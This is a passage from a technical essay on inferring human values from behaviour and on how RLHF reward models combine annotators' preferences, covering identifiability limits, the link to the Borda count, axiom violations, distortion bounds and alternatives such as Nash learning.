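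One of their theorems shows that if the algorithm's discount rate $\gamma$ differs at all from the person's, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed in any environment where actions make a difference. The theorem applies to the Boltzmann model, the model of perfectly optimal choice, and nearly any other model with a constant discount rate.

A small example shows the mechanism. A person can go straight home, which is worth 0, or visit a shop first. Two candidate reward functions value the detour as follows:

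| | Reaching the shop | Going home from the shop | Total at $\gamma = 0.95$ | Total at $\gamma = 0.97$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate B | 96 | −100 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose A is correct and the person's discount rate is 0.97. An algorithm that assumes 0.95 cannot tell A from B, because at that rate both make the detour worth 1. If it settles on B and then uses the person's real discount rate, it wrongly recommends going straight home. This can happen even when the error in the discount rate is smaller. If the assumed rate is 0.95 and the true rate is 0.951, a candidate that adds 9,500 to the first step and subtracts 10,000 from the second leads to the same mistake.

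Candidate B is a strange thing for anyone to want, but the theorem is a worst-case result, so one such candidate is enough to establish it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that excluding implausible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward remains among the candidates. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of choice led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. This is more encouraging than the theorem, whose worst case does not improve as the model gets closer to being right.

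### When ambiguity does harm

Even with a correct model of how people choose, their behaviour usually fits several possible rewards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call the reward "partially identifiable" when several would still fit with unlimited data (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2022). Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the machine will use the reward for.

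Suppose the town always picks its best available plan, and its choices show that it prefers Moderate to No change and No change to Extreme. Values of 4 for No change, 5 for Moderate and 0 for Extreme fit these choices, and so do values of 1, 5 and 0. The ambiguity is harmless while the plans stay the same, because Moderate is best under both sets of values. Now suppose engineers find that Moderate has an even chance of spoiling the drinking water as badly as Extreme would. Moderate is then worth 2.5 under both sets, so No change is best under the first set, while Moderate is still best under the second.

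Two reward functions that favour the same behaviour in one environment can favour opposite behaviour in another. Skalse and Abate (2024) give the example of a slippery floor on which someone who steps right slides straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. One reward function might give 1 point for any movement to the right. Another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If each gives the negative of these rewards for the corresponding leftward movements, both favour stepping right. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first favours stepping right and the second favours stepping left.

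Observing people in several environments reduces this kind of ambiguity, according to work by Cao and colleagues that Skalse and Abate cite. Observing someone on a single dry floor would distinguish the two rewards. But it would not distinguish a person's values from their negatives, because the anti-rational pair makes the same predictions on every floor.

### Goals stated under false expectations

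People can also say what they want, but what they ask for depends on what they expect the machine to do. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) describe a person who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot uses the nearest tea leaves, which are old and poor. The person wanted good tea but did not think to say so.

Formally, the person states a goal $G^H$, a list of facts that should hold at the end, which is only part of the true goal $G^*$. The stated goal is misaligned if the robot could take some sequence of actions that achieves $G^H$ but not $G^*$. Asking "Is that all you want?" does not reliably help, because people leave out conditions that they cannot imagine the robot violating. For example, a person asking for tea would not think to specify that it should contain water.

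Mechergui and Sreedharan's solution uses the person's mistaken beliefs as evidence. Suppose the person also describes a plan in which the robot fetches the ladder, climbs it, takes the good leaves from the top of the cupboard and makes tea. The robot can't climb ladders, so it can't follow the plan. But if it knows what the person believes about the robot, it can work out the outcome the person expects, in which the tea is made from good leaves and the ladder is beside the cupboard. The true goal must be part of that outcome. The robot can then ask about particular parts, learn that the leaves matter and the ladder does not, and find another way to reach the leaves.

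This depends on the robot having a correct model of the person's beliefs, which may be as hard to get as a correct model of how the person chooses. *Goal Alignment* also assumes that the person has a definite goal that the expected outcome would satisfy. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) shows that there may be no single reward function that meets a person's expectations both in the world as they imagine it and in the robot's actual world.

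### Assumptions about human reasoning

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that modest assumptions about how people reason may be enough to infer their values. Researchers have modelled particular biases, such as overweighting immediate rewards, and *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) adds limits on attention. Others try to learn the planner from data. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues found in 2019 that learning it separately from the reward brought significant practical difficulties.

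Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let $\beta$ vary from one human judgement to the next. A language model estimates the probability $D$ that a bias influenced the judgement, and the reward model then uses

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}},$$

where $\theta$ sets the point at which judgements start to lose influence and $k$ sets how sharply they lose it. With $\theta = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, a judgement with a 10 per cent chance of bias gets a $\beta$ of 0.98, and one with a 90 per cent chance gets 0.02.

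They tested this on 205 questions covering 8 biases and on 30,000 test cases covering 30 biases. By default, they labelled the biased answer as the preferred one three times as often as the correct answer. Models trained with the adjustment chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

The test is easier than the real problem, because the labels simulated biased people and the questions had right answers. In a well-known example, people judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which cannot be true. Logic is enough to identify that mistake, but not a mistake about what to value. For some types of bias, the detector for the larger set also pointed in the wrong direction, and Horter and colleagues reversed its sign using 20 labelled examples per bias. In doing so, they solved a small practical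 case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem with labels that encode a view of what counts as a mistake.

### Other kinds of evidence

A machine could also intervene instead of only watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. An observer sees the choices but not the results, and must decide whether the user is biased.

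Suppose a user recognises 90 per cent of successes but also mistakes 30 per cent of failures for successes. To this user, two options that succeed 50 and 80 per cent of the time appear to succeed 60 and 78 per cent of the time. An unbiased user whose options really succeed 60 and 78 per cent of the time, and who starts with the same beliefs, is exactly as likely as the biased user to make any given sequence of choices. Biechy and colleagues prove that no amount of watching their choices can tell the two users apart.

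Intervention works better for detecting confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. The observer makes a trusted option fail many times in a row. Suppose a user starts with a belief equivalent to having seen nine successes and one failure, and so expects the option to succeed 90 per cent of the time. After 20 forced failures, an unbiased user expects a 30 per cent success rate and will probably switch. A user who reads every failure as a success expects 97 per cent and stays with the option. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite number of forced failures can reveal this bias with any desired reliability, if the user is confident enough at the start.

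The method requires the observer to know in advance which kinds of user are possible, and it can fail when the user misreads results at fixed rates. It also involves deliberately making people's choices fail in order to study them. It cannot rule out the anti-rational explanation, because that explanation makes the same predictions under intervention.

Evidence about how someone reached a decision could reveal more about their values than behaviour alone. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think from his confidence that his cards are better. If Alice were a computer program, reading the code would show whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. But the reader would have to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning"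 really represents that, and human brains have no labels.

People can also give their reasons. If the town explains that Extreme would spoil its drinking water, the anti-rational and habit explanations become implausible. The town's explanation is also behaviour, so someone could interpret it perversely too. Accepting it requires assuming that people usually mean what they say, which is a mild assumption for most purposes. The larger problem is that people's accounts of their own values are unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change these accounts.

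### Values without a ground truth

Some researchers respond that there is no fixed set of values to find. Leaving a party early is usually fine, but perhaps not if the party is your sister's, and no one has a complete list of such exceptions in advance. On this view, a machine should take part in the process by which people settle and revise their values.

Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms, in *The Pursuit of Happiness*, develop a version for choices that affect several people. If Alice and Bob both want the last biscuit, they have no common scale for comparing their enjoyment. Each starts with a personal view of how much the biscuit matters to one compared with the other, and they come to agree on an exchange rate. This rate is a convention that could have been different. A machine could try to predict it without assuming that it matches any prior fact about who would enjoy the biscuit more.

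This replaces a question about hidden values with one about where a process will lead, which observation can help to answer. But designers still have to choose the process, and that choice is a normative assumption. They also have to distinguish revision of values from manipulation, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that they cannot do this from behaviour alone. If someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, they may be acting rationally on new values, or the advertisement may have distorted their judgement and left their values unchanged.

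### What would settle the question

Mathematically, behaviour does not determine values without further assumptions. Experiments could answer much of the question of how well inference works with assumptions that most people would accept. Researchers could choose reward functions and pay participants according to them, so that the correct answer is known. An algorithm would infer the rewards from the participants' choices, including their mistakes, and then recommend actions in a changed environment. If the losses from these recommendations stayed small across many kinds of change, and shrank as the model of human choice improved, Skalse and Abate's worst cases would matter less in practice. Large losses from models that predict choices well would show that the worst cases also matter outside the mathematics.

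Payments cannot stand in for everything people care about, and most real values have no independent record to check against. For these values, the best available test is whether different methods of inference agree. Researchers could infer values separately from choices, stated reasons and what people endorse after reflection, using several reasonable models of human error, and see whether the inferred values lead to the same actions. Agreement would not prove the inferred values correct, because all the methods could share a mistake. If the methods persistently disagreed, the assumptions would be determining what the machine does more than the behaviour.

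## How training on human comparisons combines preferences

Even if comparisons revealed exactly what each person valued, developers would still have to combine different people's values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they pool many people's comparisons and fit one reward model to all of them. They rarely choose a rule for settling disagreements, but the fitting procedure acts as one, and it closely matches the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

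### The Bradley–Terry model and the Borda count

The usual reward model gives each response $y$ a score $r(y)$. It is a Bradley–Terry model, which applies the noisy-rational formula from the previous section to the chance that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Training looks for the scores that minimise

$$\sum \log\Big(1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))}\Big),$$

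where the sum runs over all recorded comparisons and $y^+$ is the response that the annotator preferred. A comparison adds little to this loss if the model already scores $y^+$ far above $y^-$, and a lot if it scores $y^+$ far below.

The model has no input for who made the comparison. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such a missing influence "hidden context". It proves that the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, which here is the share of comparisons a response wins against a randomly chosen alternative. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the key equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by Ernst Zermelo.

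The proof is short. At the minimum, no small change to a single score can reduce the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every response $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big],$$

where $P$ on the right is the actual share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$. The right-hand side is the Borda count. The left-hand side is the win rate that the model predicts, which rises with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

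Suppose three voters rank A first, B second and C third, and two voters rank B first, C second and A third. A gets 6 Borda points, B gets 7 and C gets 2. B wins, although three of the five voters prefer A to both alternatives. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all their comparisons gives scores of 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C.

| Comparison | Voters who prefer the first option | Model's prediction |
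|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

No set of three scores can reproduce all three percentages. The model matches each option's average win rate (60 per cent for A, 70 for B and 20 for C), but it predicts that B usually beats A, when A usually beats B. Optimisation pressure then magnifies B's advantage. If the base model produces A and B equally often, a Boltzmann optimiser produces B 1.4 times as often as A at $k = 1$ and 21 times as often at $k = 10$.

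The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, unrestricted score for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues also assume that developers pick the pairs uniformly at random. If they don't, each opponent counts in proportion to how often it comes up, as Halpern and colleagues explain. In the example, A would come first if developers sampled C less than half as often as they sampled A and B.

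Many developers replace conflicting answers with the majority's answer before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the Borda count into Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. A would then beat B, so this data-cleaning step can decide which option wins.

In the reservoir example, Extreme wins the Borda count under the recorded values, with 4 points to Moderate's 3 and No change's 2. Under the town's true ranking, Moderate wins with 4 points, No change gets 3 and Extreme gets 2. Like majority voting, the Borda count does not protect against the wrong entry.

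### What a ranking leaves out

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' comparisons. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of customers lose 1 point each from reading about the grants, while the other 20 per cent gain 20. Mentioning the grants benefits customers by 3.2 points on average, but customers prefer the answer without them in 80 per cent of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave them out.

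The Borda count scores an option by its percentile in each person's ranking, rather than by the value each person puts on it, and then averages the percentiles. Very strong preferences therefore count for less than they would in a sum of utilities. This hurts the low-income students, but it stops a few people with extreme views from dictating the result. Supporters like that the method favours broadly acceptable options, while critics complain that these options are bland.

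Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking does match the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every option. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because opinions about the grants vary far more than opinions about other content. The researchers also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. The comparisons lack the necessary information, so changing the voting rule would not solve this problem.

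### Duplicated answers

A language model can phrase the same answer in many ways, and the number of versions in the training data is often an accident of sampling, but that number can change which answer wins. Suppose developers add three paraphrases of A to the five voters' options, and the voters are evenly split between any two versions of A. Each version of A now gets 13.5 Borda points and B gets 13, so A wins, although nobody's opinion has changed.

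Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang. It weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, and each comparison by the product of its two responses' weights. If the four versions of A together weigh as much as B or C, B wins again. Under some technical conditions, adding a close paraphrase barely changes any score. But the weights depend on how developers choose to measure the distance between two responses. A measure that treats a polite refusal and a rude one as near-duplicates would give different weights from one that does not.

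### Unanimous preferences that training reverses

Real reward models compute their scores from shared parameters, which is how they can score responses that nobody has compared. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, in which a list of numerical features describes each response and the score is a weighted sum of them. They test such models against two axioms from voting theory:

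- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one response to another, it gets the higher score.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's preferences form a ranking without cycles, the scores follow that ranking.

The Borda count already violates majority consistency, as the five-voter example shows. It always satisfies Pareto optimality, but Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward model can violate it, whether developers train the model with the Bradley–Terry loss or with any of a broad class of other losses.

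Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, use an example with a single annotator to explain why a fitted model can reverse her preference between two responses. Let response $a$ have features (1, 0), $b$ have (0, 0) and $c$ have (−0.01, 0.01). The annotator weights the features at 0.5 and 1, so she values $a$ at 0.5, $c$ at 0.005 and $b$ at 0. Suppose the squares of the model's two weights must add to 1. The loss is lowest with almost all the weight on the first feature, because this puts $a$ far above both of the others. The fitted weights are about 1 and 0.004, so $c$ scores about −0.01 and falls below $b$, even though the annotator prefers $c$.

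Disagreement among annotators limits the differences between the model's scores, as the cap on the weights does. A large gap between two scores raises the loss when people disagree about the pair, so training limits the gaps overall and makes them larger for the comparisons that affect the loss most.

The two responses in this example's reversed pair have nearly the same value, so the mistake does almost no harm. But the model applies the same weights to new responses. It would give a response with features (100, −100) a score of nearly 100, whereas the annotator values it at −50. An optimiser that finds such a response could do far more damage than the reversal.

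Hollender and Kraiczy think these axioms matter most when a developer trains a model on a short list of principles, with each principle treated as a voter. A reward model that violates Pareto optimality can then give a higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another. They prove that more flexible reward models can fail too, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. They conjecture that the same is true of transformers.

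They also find a case in which linear models always respect unanimity. The comparisons must cover every direction in the feature space evenly, the feature difference between the two options must be the same size in every comparison, and at least two voters must disagree. Real data are far from meeting these conditions, but the result suggests that developers could reduce the problem by rescaling comparisons and collecting more of the rare kinds. The guarantee fails if the size of the difference varies with direction. Majority consistency can fail even in the ideal case.

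Another approach is to write the axioms into the training problem. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) uses a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, with unanimous preferences as constraints. It breaks majority cycles by deleting some majority preferences, but never deletes a unanimous one. Every solution satisfies Pareto optimality and majority consistency, and if one option beats all the others by majority, every solution ranks it first.

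These results show that counterexamples exist, using carefully placed responses. They do not show how often a trained reward model reverses a preference that everyone shares.

### The worst-case loss of welfare

Axioms do not measure how much people lose. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure it by an alignment method's distortion,

$$\max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility under the method}}.$$

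Each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, with the same $\beta$ for everyone. A larger $\beta$ makes choices less random. A distortion of 4 means the method might achieve only a quarter of the highest possible average utility.

Randomness in people's choices helps here because it reveals how strong their preferences are. Suppose the three voters who prefer A value it at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other two value B at 1 and A at 0. At $\beta = 5$, each of the first three picks A only 62 per cent of the time, and the other two almost always pick B. A therefore wins 38 per cent of the comparisons, and the data correctly favour B.

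The comparisons still give incomplete information. Suppose that 20 per cent of people value option $a$ at 1 and everything else at 0, while 80 per cent value $a$ at 0 and everything else at 0.1. At $\beta = 5$, $a$ wins almost exactly half its comparisons with every other option, and the other options tie with one another. The comparisons therefore don't distinguish $a$ from the other options, even though its average utility is about 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

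Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

The Borda count's distortion is at most the square of this number, and for large $\beta$ it is at least about $\beta$, which is twice the minimum.

| $\beta$ | Largest share of the best average that any method can guarantee | Share that the Borda count is proven to achieve |
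|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 16% |
| 10 | 20% | 4% |

A KL penalty can make RLHF much worse. Suppose that 3 per cent of people value $b$ at 1 and the other responses at 0, while the other 97 per cent value $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.2 and $b$ at 0. At $\beta = 5$, $b$ wins 3.6 per cent of its comparisons with $c$, and $a$ wins 3.2 per cent. If nearly all the comparisons involve $c$, the reward model scores $b$ slightly above $a$. If the base model also almost never produces $c$, the penalty keeps $c$ rare, so training mostly shifts the model from $a$ towards $b$, even though the average utility of $b$ is 0.03 and that of $a$ is 0.19. In a similar example at $\beta = 10$, the ratio between the two averages is about 500. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$, and that it has no limit if developers choose the two responses in each pair in a correlated way.

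This worst case requires a large mismatch between the responses people compare and those the base model produces. Such a mismatch is easy to create, for example by reusing people's comparisons of another model's answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the responses match.

### Misreporting preferences

People who know how the votes combine may lie about their preferences. If two of the three voters who prefer A claim that B is their last choice, B drops to 5 Borda points and A wins with 6. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count rewards such lies, so Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that RLHF annotators have the same incentive.

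Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) reach an apparently opposite conclusion in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They prove that ordinary RLHF gives people the same expected welfare as picking a random annotator for each query and following that person's choice. If annotators answer without random errors, none of them can gain by lying.

The two results assume different amounts of optimisation. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a system that chooses between two responses with the probabilities that the reward model predicts. When that system chooses between B and C, a voter who has lied about B is more likely to get C, which the voter likes less. A system that always picks the highest-scoring response removes this drawback, because the order of the lower-scoring responses doesn't affect its choice. More optimisation pressure therefore gives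 annotators more reason to lie.

A drawback of following a random annotator is that if a small group cares intensely about something and nearly everyone else weakly prefers the opposite, the annotator will usually side with the majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting distortion has no upper limit, although they found only limited losses in four data sets of real choices. They also mention the Median-of-MLEs, a method by Kleine Buening and colleagues that leaves annotators with almost nothing to gain from lying when the system learns from noisy comparisons.

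### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

One alternative is to stop reducing comparisons to a single score. A maximal lottery chooses an option at random, with probabilities such that no other lottery would beat it on average in a majority comparison. Formally, if $M(y,y')$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$ minus the share who prefer $y'$ to $y$, a lottery $p$ is maximal when

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p,\;y'\sim q}\big[M(y,y')\big] \ge 0 \quad\text{for every lottery } q.$$

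If one option beats every other by majority, the lottery always selects it, so the five voters get A. If majority preferences form a cycle with equal margins, as in the reservoir example with the fishers' altered ranking, each option gets a probability of one third. Arrow's theorem does not rule this method out, because the result is a lottery instead of a ranking.

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to whole policies. Developers train a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer. They then train the policy against copies of itself, rewarding it when the model predicts that people would prefer its response, until it approaches a point where no other policy would beat it. A KL penalty can keep the policy and its opponent close to the base model.

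Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, with or without a KL limit and regardless of how developers choose the pairs. In the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$, people prefer $a$ to $b$ in 71 per cent of direct comparisons, so Nash learning favours $a$.

The guarantee covers only the worst case, so a method that has it can still do worse than another on a particular problem. In the Pell Grant example, where choices were not random, a maximal lottery also selects what the well-off majority prefers. Exact duplicates do not affect the outcome, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can, however close they are. When people's preferences form a cycle, two users who ask the same question may get different answers by chance, which is harmless for a poem but hard to defend for a decision about benefits. In the reservoir example,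 the lottery gives the same results as majority voting, so it does not protect against the wrong entry either.

### Several scores instead of one

Other methods keep the reward model but record disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to predict a range of scores for each response. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data affects people's judgements. The system can then use a score near the bottom of the range as a precaution.

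They tested this on a data set from Anthropic in which some annotators were instructed to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both gets no information about which instruction an annotator followed. The researchers measured how often each model ranked a harmful response above a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, and how often its rankings matched annotators' judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

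| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes from caution, since the same model does worse than the ordinary one when it uses the average score. The models also detected the mixture of instructions. In another version of the method, the responses themselves explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores for the separate data sets, but only 53% for the combined one. The experiment tested reward models from 2023 and did not train chatbots with them, and the "voters" were two instructions rather than people with different values.

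Developers can also fit a separate reward model for each group of annotators. Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF uses these models to protect the group that would do worst. Halpern and three colleagues fit a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the split in people's opinions, without dividing annotators into groups. A system with several models can show a user several answers, write a statement that most people could accept, choose the model closest to the user's views, or pick one at random.

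This requires richer data. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views, but that two per person can be enough under mild conditions. Response times may also show how strongly people feel.

### Maximising welfare in impact space

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate each person's preferences separately and then combine them openly. They assume that person $n$'s utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, with weights $\theta_n$. For a choice $z$ between two responses, let $\alpha_z$ be the difference between their features. A model with parameters $\theta$ has the impact

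$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta) - \tfrac12\big)\Big],$$

and person $n$'s gain over choosing at random is simply $\theta_n\cdot\psi$. The set of achievable impacts is convex and has flat sides when there are finitely many queries. Maximising total welfare is therefore a linear problem, and designers can add constraints such as $\theta_n \cdot \psi \ge b_n$, which guarantees person $n$ a minimum gain. Each binding constraint has the same effect as giving that person extra weight in the sum.

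A lottery over the reservoir plans shows how such a floor works. Suppose that no group may do worse than it would if the authority chose one of the three plans at random. On the recorded values, the best lottery gives Moderate a 7/9 chance and Extreme a 2/9 chance. On the true values, its total averages 13.9, compared with 10 for always choosing Extreme, because the fishers' values were recorded correctly and their floor limits how often Extreme can be chosen.

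The researchers applied their method to the choices of 2,387 people who had compared language-model responses, using 15 features per response. RLHF, the random-annotator rule and simply maximising total welfare all left some people worse off than choosing at random. Floors removed the harm below the chosen level but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of this loss came from a few people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

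The floors hold for each person's estimated preferences, so the test does not show that these people would have been happier with the resulting model. Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the scale of each person's utility, and here, as with the farmers and the town in the previous section, people who choose more consistently count for more in the sum. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives power to whoever sets the weights and floors, but point out that RLHF already gives such power to whoever chooses the annotators.

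### Whether voting axioms are the right standard

An election needs one winner because everyone has to live with the result, but a chatbot can give different users different answers, such as telling one student about Pell Grants and leaving them out for another. If the chatbot knows enough about the user, there may be no disagreement to settle. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) argue that classical social choice is a poor match for the scale and adaptivity of systems like these, although they treat its axioms as a useful vocabulary for auditing such systems.

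This objection is strong against majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that axiom too, because it can require a system to follow one group entirely when that group has 51 per cent of the vote and switch to the other when its share drops to 49 per cent. The objection is much weaker against Pareto optimality and robustness to duplicates. A reward model trained for one person can still reverse that person's preferences, as their single-annotator case shows, and its scores can still change because one answer appears in ten paraphrases.

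Personalisation also has limits. Most users provide too little feedback to train a separate model, so personalised methods still learn much of each user's reward from other people's data. Halpern and colleagues add that tailoring answers to each user may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

Some choices also affect people other than the user. The town and the fishers must share one reservoir, and the preferences of the person asking are not enough to decide whether a chatbot should help them harass someone. Developers still need a rule for combining preferences in these cases. Deciding which requests to treat this way is itself a shared choice, and people disagree about it, for example over whether a chatbot should write political messages that mislead without stating anything false.
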